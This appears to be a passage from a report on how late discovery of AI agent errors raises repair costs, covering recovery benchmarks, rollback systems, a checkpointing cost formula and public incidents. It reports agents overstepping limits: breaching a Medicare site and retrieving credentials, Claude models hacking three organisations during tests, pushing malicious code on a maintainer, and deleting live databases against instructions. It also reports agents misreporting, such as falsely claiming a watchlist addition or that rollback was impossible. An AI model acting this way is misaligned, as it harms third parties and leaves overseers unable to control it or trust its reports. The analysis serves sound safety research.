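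No fix disappeared during the delay in any of the 23 settled cases. In nine of them, it was already too late to fix the error at the next step, while the other 14 errors could still have been fixed at the last step. This is evidence against a gradual loss of the chance to recover, but it comes from a narrow set of tasks in which nobody else uses the records. In a real company, someone might act on a wrong record while the agent is still working, which could remove a fix partway through the delay.

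The standard for "impossible to fix" was also strict. In one of the nine runs, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for that, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user it had added the stock to the list. The trading system could cancel the order, which would satisfy many users, but could not delete it from the records, so Dokme and colleagues counted the error as unfixable.

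An error can remain fixable while the repair gets longer. Some models that never corrected an error kept changing the affected record, for example by buying data for the wrong phone line. gpt-oss-20b did this in 26% of its customer-service runs on errors with a known fix. Dokme and colleagues didn't judge whether each further change was a mistake, but any mistakes would make the repair longer.

The number of model calls per full recovery varied widely between models. For the errors with a known fix in customer service and scripted requests, a run with a plan took a median of 7 to 12 model calls. Dividing all the calls by the number of full recoveries gives 21 calls per recovery for GPT-6.1-sol, 27 for Gemma-4-31B, between 69 and 108 for five other models, 391 for Qwen3-235B and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B. The remaining three models never fully recovered. The two highest figures each come from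 one success in 37 attempts, so a second success would have roughly halved them.

Corrections were usually short. When the open models successfully corrected an error with a plan, the correction took a median of two calls in customer service and one in scripted requests. Most of the effort went into failed attempts and finishing the task. All these measurements are for errors only one step old, so they don't show how much more work an older error takes to fix.

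### Why agents repair programs more easily than records

Agents did much better at repair in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026). They wrote programs that played games, adjusted the capacity of a simulated online service, or compiled a daily report from personal apps, all without calling a model at every step. Cao and colleagues then changed the environment. When a program lost more than half of its performance, they asked the agent that had written it to repair it.

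The main obstacle to recovery here was noticing the failure. The agents had written checks for their programs, but in four of five settings the checks on programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed between 52% and 89% of failures. In one game, a submarine has to rescue divers, and a program checked that reaching a diver increased the diver count by one. When the divers began to swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never produced a result and the program kept failing without raising an alarm.

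Once called, Codex repaired 161 of 169 unreported failures across three settings without being told what had changed. These figures exclude 40 programs that failed after one change to the submarine game, because Cao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone could still complete the task. Some other models were much worse at repair. Of all failures in the online-service task, 65% were unreported and later repaired by the agent for Qwen3.8-27B, but only about 10% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and Gemma-4-31B, mainly because those two models' repairs didn't work.

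Codex used GPT-6.1-sol, which fully recovered in only 27% of its *SecondChance* runs, even with a repair plan. The comparison is closer for Gemma-4-31B, because both studies tested it in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. It repaired at least 77% of its failed report programs in the other study, but in *SecondChance* it fully recovered from only six of 54 errors with a plan.

A report program collects information and produces a new report each time it runs, so the agent can edit the program and rerun it until the report is right, whatever earlier reports got wrong. In *SecondChance*, the agent had to restore stored data, and each new attempt started from whatever the last one had left behind. Some changes were especially hard to reverse. With a plan, models restored a deleted record in only two of 60 runs. *SecondChance* also required the agent to finish the task without damaging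 anything else, while Cao and colleagues counted a program as repaired if it regained at least half of its original performance.

The website GPT-5 put in the wrong directory is more like one of these programs, because an agent can move the pages or generate them again. A run that edits customer accounts is more like the tasks in *SecondChance*. The kind of work may therefore affect the chance of recovery more than the number of steps since the error does.

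Delay still reduced the programs' totals. In simulated ten-day deployments of the submarine game, the environment changed before day 4. Failing programs achieved 35% of their normal total if nobody called the agent, 46% if they relied on their own checks, and 86% if someone called it on the day of the change. Most of the loss came from the days when the program kept running badly. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer while keeping the same checks added only one percentage point, because the checks often failed to call it. The simulation used the same recorded repair no matter when the call came, so it assumed that a longer delay did not make the repair harder.

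### The same errors repaired early and late

A small experiment in *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing early and late repair directly. The researchers ran 32 short tasks, such as processing a refund, three times each. In 72 of the 96 runs, they planted one wrong decision, such as choosing the wrong order or skipping a policy check. They then tried four responses on the same set of runs, so the cases stayed the same, unlike in *CUA-Recovery*.

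| Response to the error | Correct final result | No unsafe operation | Both | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 8.0 |
| Repair after the run had failed | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.1 |
| Warning during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 12.5 |
| Warning that also identified the faulty step | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 11.2 |

Late repair produced a correct final result about as often as early repair, but it took more steps. The 24 clean runs needed no repair, so the averages imply that each faulty run took about 10.8 extra steps when the error was found late and 6.0 when a warning came during the run. Late repair also couldn't erase unsafe operations, such as a change to the wrong order, from the permanent record.

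Identifying the faulty step saved about another 1.7 steps per faulty run. The number of runs that passed both tests rose from 82 to 84, a difference that could easily be chance. As in *SecondChance*, knowing where the error was had little effect on whether agents recovered, but here it did shorten recovery.

In these figures, late repair took about 1.8 times as many extra steps as early repair, but some of the saving from early repair may come from better information. A warning during the run came with evidence of what had gone wrong, whereas after a failed run the agent learned only that it had failed. The detector also caught every planted error without a false alarm, far better than the monitors that Zhao and colleagues tested on real coding runs. The experiment used a single model with its reasoning mode switched off. The original runs averaged only eight steps, so even the late repairs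 dealt with errors at most a few steps old.

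## The cost of returning to a saved state and redoing the work

An agent that learns of an error can patch its current work, restart the task, or go back to a point before the error and continue from there. The last option requires a *saved state*, a stored copy of the agent's context and working files. Returning to a saved state and continuing from it is called a *rollback*. If rollback is reliable and takes little time and compute, finding errors late may matter much less than the old software figures suggest.

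### How a rollback works

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a state each time the agent's model produces an output. Each saved state contains the conversation so far and a snapshot of the workspace files. The two have to match. Otherwise, the conversation could refer to files that no longer exist, or the workspace could contain files that the agent has no record of writing.

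When the agent decides it is stuck, it asks for a list of up to 80 saved states, each with a summary of what the agent did next. It picks one and writes a note for the next attempt, recording which assumptions proved wrong and what to try instead. The software then ends the current attempt and cuts the conversation back to the chosen point. It reverts changed files, brings back deleted ones and removes new ones. It reads the results of earlier commands from the log instead of running them again, so an email sent before the saved state isn't sent twice. Finally, it adds the notes from all the abandoned attempts to the conversation, and the agent carries on. The software restores only the workspace, so it doesn't undo an email sent after the saved state.

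Zhuang and colleagues tested how much each part matters by removing it. GPT-5.4 worked on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full rollback | 87.8% |
| Rollback without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Rollback without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Rollback without the notes | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rollback. If the software doesn't roll back the files, the agent resumes with a conversation that describes a clean workspace, while the actual workspace is full of abandoned changes. If it leaves out the notes, the agent loses what it learned and can easily repeat the mistake.

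### The expected amount of work

Suppose a run has *n* steps, and the agent has a chance *e* of making an error at each step. It saves its state after every *k* steps. At the end of each of these segments, it runs a test that is always right and takes as much work as *c* steps. If the test fails, the agent returns to the start of the segment and does all *k* steps again.

A segment passes only if all its steps are correct, which has probability (1 − *e*)*ᵏ*. The agent therefore needs an average of 1/(1 − *e*)*ᵏ* attempts, just as a die needs an average of six throws to produce a six. Each attempt costs *k* + *c*, and there are *n*/*k* segments, so the expected total is

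$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k} \cdot \frac{k + c}{(1-e)^k}$$

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula for agents. It is related to a 1974 rule for deciding how often a long computation should save its progress. The table applies the formula with tests that take five steps each. The last column divides the steps needed when testing only at the end by the steps needed with segments of about the best length.

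| Error rate per step | Steps in the run | Error rate × length | Cost if tested only at the end | Cost if tested in segments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 116 | 116 (*k* = 50) | 1.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 287 | 153 (*k* = 20) | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 2,733 | 1,149 (*k* = 70) | 2.4 |
| 3% | 100 | 3 | 2,208 | 203 (*k* = 10) | 10.9 |

The extra work caused by testing late depends mainly on the error rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, an agent loses almost nothing by waiting until the end of a 100-step run to test, but waiting until the end of a 1,000-step run more than doubles its work. At 3%, even 100 steps is too long to go without a test, because only about one attempt in 21 finishes without an error.

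This penalty arises because late testing makes each failure longer and failures more frequent. With a 1% error rate and one final test, the agent averages 1.7 failed attempts of 105 steps each. With a test after each 20-step segment, it averages 1.1 failed attempts of 25 steps each. Each failure therefore wastes about four times as many steps when the test comes late, which is cost escalation in the sense used here. Failures are also more frequent because a longer stretch gives the agent more chances to go wrong again while redoing it. The four extra tests take 20 steps and save about 154 steps of rework.

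The formula also puts a limit on the penalty. An agent that gets a whole task right half the time needs two attempts on average, so testing only at the end can do little more than double the total work. At a 20% success rate, the limit is about fivefold. Redoing work could make the total 100 times larger only if the agent succeeded on about 1% of its attempts, and few people would let an agent that unreliable work unsupervised.

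To find the best segment length, we set the derivative of *T(k)* to zero, which gives

$$k^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{4c}{\beta}} - c\right), \qquad \beta = -\ln(1-e)$$

When errors are rare and tests take little work, the best segment length is close to √(*c*/*e*), so an agent with a quarter of the error rate can work about twice as long between tests. The exact length matters little. In the case with a 1% error rate, the best length is 20 steps, which gives a total of 153 steps. Segments of 10 would raise the total to 166, and segments of 50 would raise it to 182. If the work of a test is proportional to the number of steps it covers, as when somebody reads every step, the best length falls to a single step, because longer segments no longer reduce the work of testing.

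### What the formula leaves out

In the model, a single error makes the agent throw away a whole segment. An agent that can find the faulty step and redo only the steps that depend on it will do better. In the model, redoing a step also takes as much work as doing it the first time, restoring a saved state takes no work, and nothing has happened outside the workspace.

It also treats each new attempt as independent of the earlier ones. A note about the failed attempt may improve the odds of success, but an agent that would repeat the same faulty plan can keep failing indefinitely. In METR's data, most sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that this kind of repeated failure is common. If the agent can't do the task at all, the expected number of attempts is infinite.

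Tests are also rarely perfect. Suppose an agent tests its work after every step, and the test misses 20% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones (these rates are invented). Under another formula from Zhao, Guo and colleagues, the share of accepted steps with an error would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. Over 100 steps, 19% of runs would still contain an undetected error, compared with 63% without tests. Every state saved after a missed error contains that error, so rolling back to the latest saved state may restore it.

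Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested their predictions on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out chains of 16 arithmetic operations, each using the previous answer, and got about 4.9% of the operations wrong. A program checked each segment of the chain without error, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. For four-operation segments, with each check counted as one call, the formula predicted a total of 24.4 calls, and the measured total was 24.2. The measured number of attempts implies that a single check at the end would have brought the total to about 35. For all three check sizes, the formula also correctly identified which of the tested segment lengths needed the fewest calls.

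This experiment was built to fit most of the assumptions, so it provides little evidence about messy work such as fixing a program. Even here, some operations went wrong far more often than others. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that the formula can still be useful when error rates vary. If the error rate always stays between two limits, whatever has happened before, the expected cost stays between the values the formula gives for those limits.

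### Whether redone work costs as much as the original

In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much an extra saved state helps a coding agent recover. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4, worked on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Each run had three or four stages, which Akewar and Ranjan call steps, though a stage could contain dozens of actions. They stopped the agent partway through and let it recover once with the extra saved state and once without it, which gave them 53 matched pairs of recoveries.

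On the ten tasks that the agent solved, the first saved state cut the average recovery time from 201 seconds to 101. The 100 seconds saved was only 64% of the 157 seconds that the preserved stage had originally taken. A second saved state, one stage later, preserved 42 seconds of work but did not measurably shorten recovery. Recovery took 1.1 seconds longer on average, with a 95% interval from 9.5 seconds longer to 8.4 seconds shorter.

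Akewar and Ranjan conclude that a recovering agent works out a solution afresh instead of replaying its earlier steps, so the time originally spent is a poor guide to the time saved. On this reading, redoing the work took less time than doing it originally. Their other figures suggest a different reason for the small savings. The table compares the average time each recovery took with the time the original runs still needed from the same point. The comparison is rough because the rows cover different mixtures of tasks.

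| Agent resumed from | Time left in the original runs | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 233 seconds | 227 seconds |
| The end of stage 1 | 61 seconds | 109 seconds |
| The end of stage 2 | 15 seconds | 103 seconds |
| The end of stage 3 | 5 seconds | 96 seconds |

Starting over took about as long as the original run. Resuming near the end took about 96 seconds, though the original run had finished the same remaining work in five. The agent apparently spent most of the 96 seconds working out where the task stood and checking the work again. Saving a state took only about four seconds and restoring one about ten, so these steps explain little of the delay.

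A saved state is therefore worth having only if it protects more work than the agent must do to resume from it. This fixed amount of extra work matters less in long runs. In the formula's 1% case, if every return to a saved state took the agent ten extra steps, the total with 20-step segments would rise from 153 steps to 164, still far below the 287 steps needed when testing only at the end.

The runs were very short, and 74% of the original work fell in the first stage, so the second saved state could protect little additional work. The failures were also crashes that the researchers caused. A crash leaves the last saved state as good as the work was when it was saved, but after an unnoticed wrong step, the latest saved states may all contain the error, and an older one can be much more useful.

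### Going back compared with starting again or carrying on

Zhuang and colleagues used their 82 engineering tasks to compare rollback with the two alternatives: carrying on from the current state, and starting again with a record of earlier failures. After each failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had not met. A run ended when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement.

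| Model | Carrying on | Starting again | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomy images and produce a catalogue without altering six deliberately damaged files. The agent that carried on repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files, and it could not recreate them exactly. The agent that started again recovered the files each time but lost its finished repairs, and none of its 26 fresh attempts met every requirement. The agent with rollback also used the wrong setting, but it went back to the moment before it ran the program and finished the task with its repairs intact.

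Rollback also helped runs that were already stuck. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and continued each one twice from the point where it had ended, once with rollback and once without. The agent completed 15 tasks with rollback and four without it. Rollback therefore rescued some runs whose errors were found very late, but 35 of the 50 still failed with it.

Zhuang and colleagues wrote the rules for this benchmark themselves, and its tasks often involve operations that destroy information, which favours rollback. The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built. Success rates there were 83.1% with rollback, 78.7% when carrying on and 70.8% when starting again. The study also set no limit on steps or time, so it measures how often the agents succeeded but not how many steps or how much time each recovery took.

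*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports how long rollback takes. Its agent sets up the languages, libraries and tools needed to run a software project. It groups related commands into blocks, tests each block, and saves a copy of the whole environment when the test passes. If a block fails, the agent first tries to repair it, and returns to an earlier block only when the evidence suggests the problem started there.

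In their opening example, an agent installs the wrong version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, at command 7. The installation succeeds, and the problem appears only at command 14, when the project's web interface fails to start. Undoing the last command would leave the wrong version in place. Returning to the start of the responsible block keeps commands 1 to 3 but requires redoing the other 11. Returning to a saved state preserves little work when the error came early. In the failed Terminal-Bench runs described earlier, the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through, so even a perfect rollback at the end would keep only that first quarter.

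A normal forward action took the system an average of 0.5 to 1.7 minutes, depending on the benchmark. Repairing the current block took 0.6 to 4.9 minutes. Rollback, including the replay of later blocks, averaged 9.9, 16.8 and 38.0 minutes on three benchmarks. Errors from earlier blocks took longer to fix than errors in the current one, as expected if errors take longer to fix the later they are found. But the agent used rollback only when it attributed the error to an earlier block, often after local repairs had failed, so these errors were probably harder to begin with. Also, only 20 projects used rollback, and 14 of them succeeded.

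The placement of saved states matters a great deal, but the formula leaves it out because it treats all steps alike. The system succeeded on 49 of 54 projects when its blocks followed the natural stages of the work. When Li and colleagues cut the same kind of script into eight arbitrary pieces, it succeeded on 26, barely more than the 25 for a version that rewrote the whole script after every failure.

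### When every test is expensive

In the formula, the best segment length increases with the resources each test requires, but never exceeds about 1/*e* steps. A project to convert a Japanese weather simulation shows what else can go wrong when tests require a lot of resources. Hoshino, Kato and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code to adapt 162 sections of the program to graphics processors (*Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code*, 2026). They needed realistic data to test each section by itself, so they inserted commands to record the program's variables and then simulated a real typhoon. Each simulation took about an hour.

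The full job needed more than 2,000 of these insertions. Hundreds were valid only under certain settings, and a wrong one could crash the simulation. At 99% accuracy, about 20 insertions would be missing or wrong. The agent often fixed only the insertion that had caused the crash and restarted the simulation, even when similar mistakes remained elsewhere. If each hour-long simulation exposed one mistake, finding all 20 would take 20 hours, though each correction might be a single line.

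Hoshino and colleagues' remedy was a rule that, after a crash, the agent must search for similar mistakes before rerunning anything. They tested it on a smaller version of the task, with 15 sections and a shorter simulation. With written instructions alone, five attempts needed 5, 7, 2, 1 and 3 simulations, an average of 3.6. With the rule added, four attempts needed 3, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.75. They excluded a fifth because the agent had sent its simulation to a queue against instructions. With so few attempts and such overlapping results, some of the difference could be luck.

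They also let the agent find some missing variables before any simulation began, using a test that takes fewer resources. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, can reject code that uses a variable without declaring how the parallel threads share it, and these rejections showed the agent which variables were missing.

One error still got past the early tests. The agent had left out a branch of the code that did not run when the simulation recorded its data. The mistake appeared only after the researchers put the converted sections back into the full program. They then had to return to the earlier version of the affected section, restore the branch, and retest both the original and converted versions.

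### Whether cheap regeneration flattens the curve

If an agent can rewrite a program in minutes, an error found late may no longer be worth worrying about. Mountain Goat Software, which trains software teams, makes a version of this argument in *The Cost of Change Curve Is Outdated*. The company accepts that Boehm's curve was right for its time, but argues that the curve has been flattening for decades and that AI is flattening it further by reducing the human time needed to revise code. According to the article, a late change that once took weeks now often takes hours or days, and waiting for feedback becomes the main cost. The article offers no measurements, and it concedes that the curve is not completely flat.

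Cheaper steps reduce the cost of both early and late fixes, but they don't necessarily reduce the ratio between them. If the price of a step fell by 90%, both fixes in the invented sales analysis would cost a tenth as much, and the late one would still cost ten times as much as the early one. The ratio falls only if the cost of late fixes falls by a larger percentage than the cost of early ones.

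The ratio may not matter, though, if both amounts are tiny. Rewriting the whole setup script after each failure cost Li and colleagues an average of $0.37 per project in model fees. Even ten times that would pay for only a few minutes of an engineer's time. For a self-contained task with a reliable automatic test, a firm can reasonably let the agent fail and try again.

Rewriting is less attractive when it may introduce new mistakes. Rewriting the whole script was the most expensive method that Li and colleagues tested, and it failed on more than half of the projects. Rewriting only the failed block was much cheaper, at $0.12 per project, and succeeded on 74%, while repairing the block cost $0.31 and succeeded on 91%. A model can also change parts that were correct, so a person who has already checked the first version of a report may have to read all of the second.

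In the weather project, preparing the tests took more than half of the development time. Once the agent had a working test for a section, converting that section took relatively little work. When code is easy to write, testing can still take most of the time, partly because an hour-long simulation runs no faster.

Mountain Goat Software recommends getting feedback sooner instead of trying to perfect requirements in advance. This is an argument against long planning before the work starts, and it does not justify leaving an agent's errors undiscovered until the end of a run.

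## Effects outside the run that cannot be undone

Rolling back a run does not undo its outside effects. In the run where an agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", Wang, Wen and colleagues count only two outside changes among 98 actions: the new account name and a message to the wrong colleague. Returning the agent to its first step would have undone neither. An administrator could have changed the name back, but nobody could have taken back a message the colleague had already read.

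### Reversible, compensable and final effects

An outside effect is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier condition, for example by changing an account name back. It is *compensable* if it can't be undone but someone can make up for it, for example with a refund or a published correction. It is *final* if neither is possible. Disclosed data is the usual example, because a person who deletes a confidential file after reading it still knows what it contained.

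*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought a dozen for about $31, which a refund would settle. But compensation often covers only part of the harm. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte used a language model to help write a $440,000 report for the Australian government, which published it with invented references. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment and issued a corrected version, according to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. The academic who had found the errors objected that the new version replaced single fake references with several others, which suggested that the original claims were never based on any particular source.

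Whether an effect counts as permanent can depend on who is trying to undo it. One agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and then reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The gym's staff might have been able to. The answer also depends on how strict the definition is. Dokme and colleagues counted the share order as unfixable because it stayed in the records after cancellation, but it is compensable by the definition used here.

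An effect that can be undone at first can become irreversible before anyone notices the error. For example, a warehouse might ship a wrong order that the customer could have cancelled the day before.

### What delay adds to the first loss

The invented figures below show how the same delay in finding an error can affect the costs of three errors differently. In the first, an agent sends a customer file to the wrong company. In the second, it makes ten duplicate invoice payments a day, and each takes $20 of staff time to reclaim. In the third, it deletes records. The firm keeps backups for 30 days and can restore the records from them for $500, but after that it must rebuild the records by hand for $40,000.

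| Error | Found after 1 day | Found after 10 days | Found after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer file sent to the wrong company | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Invoices paid twice | $200 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| Records deleted, with backups kept for 30 days | $500 | $500 | $40,000 |

The disclosure is the most expensive error, but finding it late adds nothing to its cost because the whole loss occurs when the file leaves. Late discovery makes the duplicate payments 60 times as expensive and the deletion 80 times as expensive. The deletion's entire increase comes on the day the last backup expires.

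The first row assumes that the disclosure happens once and goes no further. If the agent sends a new file every day, each disclosure is a separate loss that can't be undone. Such losses can add up quickly. When the OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of an alignment director at Meta, she noticed at once, but the commands she sent from her phone didn't stop it. It had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer.

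Harm can also spread without any further action by the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that the coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a faulty access check that went into more than 170 applications before anyone caught it. One of those applications exposed 18,697 user records.

Duties to notify are a third way the loss can grow. People whose data has leaked may need to change passwords or watch their accounts, and they can't begin until somebody tells them. Where the law sets a deadline for telling them, missing it can add a penalty unrelated to the size of the original loss.

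### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose an agent saves its state at step 20, pays a supplier's invoice at step 22, finds an unrelated error at step 25 and rolls back to step 20. Its context no longer includes the payment, so it may well pay the invoice again. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that current rollback systems allow this.

Conventional software has a standard way to avoid paying twice when it retries a request. It attaches a label, called an *idempotency key*, to each payment request and reuses that label on any retry. The payment service ignores any request whose label it has already processed. But an agent's model writes the request afresh each time, and on the second attempt it might word the payment reference differently or combine two invoices. If the software derives the label from the content of the request, the new label won't match the old one and the payment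 will go through again. Agent frameworks also often keep no record of which outside effects they have already caused.

The harness could instead base the label on something the model can't reword, such as the supplier's invoice number, and keep a list of completed payments that a rollback doesn't erase. The notes that Zhuang and colleagues' system carries over from abandoned attempts might also help, but only if the agent had recorded the payment in them.

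Finding an error late increases the risk of repeating actions that affect the world outside the run, because a longer rollback covers more of them. If an agent pays one invoice every three steps, rolling back six steps risks repeating two payments, and rolling back 60 steps risks repeating 20.

### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement.

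Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the delays, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent acted early on 19 June, Australian time. After a review covering "billions" of training and evaluation runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, another 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. Officials didn't fully know what the agent had done until they met OpenAI on 22 September, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI*, a Vietnamese newspaper report citing the responsible minister.

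Discovery delay, as defined here, ended in August, but Services Australia did not learn of the weakness for another month and could not close it until then. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". The agency might have preferred an unconfirmed warning. The Australian government could also have noticed the breach in June. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that it is also investigating why its own systems missed the breach.

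The hack itself seems to have done little damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the website held totals rather than individual medical records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The government has since published the data that the agent reached, so the 83-day delay probably didn't make that exposure any worse. The forensic investigation and the closure of the website would probably have followed even a same-day warning, so they resulted mostly from the hack rather than the delay.

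The delay left the weakness open for almost three months, during which somebody else could have used it. Australia's home affairs minister said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours, down from about two and a half years, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His figure may not apply to a weakness that only OpenAI knew about. The prime minister said in September that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network.

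The delay could be more serious if the model obtained credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but its public statement of 28 September, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Someone who has seen a password can use it until its owner changes it, so the harm can keep growing after the first loss. Whether it did here depends on what the credentials opened and whether they still worked.

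The delay also had political consequences. The prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the wait and the choice of inbox, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) the company apologised for its handling of the response. The government set up a taskforce and later accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. We can't cleanly separate the effects of the delay from those of the intrusion itself, since an AI agent breaking into a government system might have led to a review and new rules even with prompt notice. The timeline gives dates but not hours of work or money spent, so we can't use it to estimate what either cost.

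The proposed rules would make the consequences of late reporting clearer. Companies that report in time could expect some protection from penalties, so reporting one day late might lead to far larger penalties than reporting one day early. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI's own policy puts public reports on cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. There is good reason to delay publication while a weakness remains unfixed, but it doesn't apply to privately warning the owner of the affected system.

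### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the incidents back to April, so at least 13 weeks passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests. Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing the logs of more than 141,000 test runs, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*.

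In this case, much of the harm from late detection may have come from repeating the same error. All three breaches came from the same false assumption about internet access. Noticing the first one immediately and cutting the connection would probably have prevented any later breaches. The number prevented would depend on how far apart the breaches were.

The delay in finding the first breach also added to the work of searching the logs. Anthropic would have had to check its earlier tests whenever the breach came to light, but each further week of testing added more runs to check. To use invented rates, if software flagged 1% of the 141,000 runs and a person spent ten minutes on each flagged run, the review would take 235 hours.

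In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had then halted external cyber evaluations, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and moved staff. These measures were probably expensive, but we can't infer from them how much harm late discovery caused, because a company that found such a breach on the day it happened might also stop its tests until it understood the cause. To isolate the effect of delay, we would need to know how much shorter the pause would have been if the breach had been found in April, and what the three organisations lost and when.

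A British case had a much shorter delay. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute began an evaluation on 25 July and told the company on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the evaluation's scope. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models had taken 19 actions to try to hack third parties. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute helped to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the affected users, and found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer had rejected the code. If the maintainer had accepted it, even a nine-day delay might have been long enough for other people to install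 it.

### Deletions that happen in seconds

An older case shows that people can also misjudge whether an effect can be undone. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a company founder, Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. He learned of the deletion only after it was complete. Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback then worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the data by hand unnecessarily, or waited until the stored copies expired and the loss became permanent.

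The deletion was the direct harm from the act, and the agent's wrong answer caused the hours he spent believing the data were gone. We can't learn much from either about the harm of finding an error late, since nothing suggests that the deletion stayed hidden for long.

In 2026, another coding agent, made by Cursor, deleted the live database of the company PocketOS and all of its volume-level backups in about nine seconds, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues. A person watching could hardly have read the command in that time. Finding such an error sooner can't save the database. Only a restriction on the command, an approval step before it ran, or a backup the agent couldn't delete could have done that.

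### What public incident records can tell us

Wang, Zhu and colleagues took their 695 incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. Four of the 12 concern what happened after something went wrong. The researchers counted autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the system's contributions and high if the system worked on its own between points of human involvement.

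| Failure | All incidents (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or take over failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Those affected could not undo, correct or obtain a remedy for the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

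One incident can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added together. Of the incidents in the first two rows, earlier discovery might have helped in the 152 where nobody noticed the error in time. In the other 60, the failure was visible but there was too little time to stop it, or none, as at PocketOS, so a faster alarm would have achieved little. Of those 60, 54 involved high autonomy.

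The study counts publicly reported incidents, so 54 in 242 is not the rate at which autonomous failures leave no time to intervene, and the researchers draw no conclusions from differences in category size. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot, so many of the incidents are not agent runs as defined here. The collections span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy incidents fall mostly in the later years, when the systems were also more capable. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which implies that the search missed about 230 incidents in all.

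Selection is a bigger problem for studying delay. News reports favour severe outcomes, and an error that a company catches and fixes internally rarely reaches a public database. Suppose people catch 900 errors within minutes and another 100 after several weeks, and that 1% of the first group and 10% of the second cause enough harm to make the news. The database would then contain nine errors caught early and ten caught late, so more than half of its incidents would involve late discovery, although only a tenth of all the errors did. It would also omit errors whose harm nobody traced to an agent.

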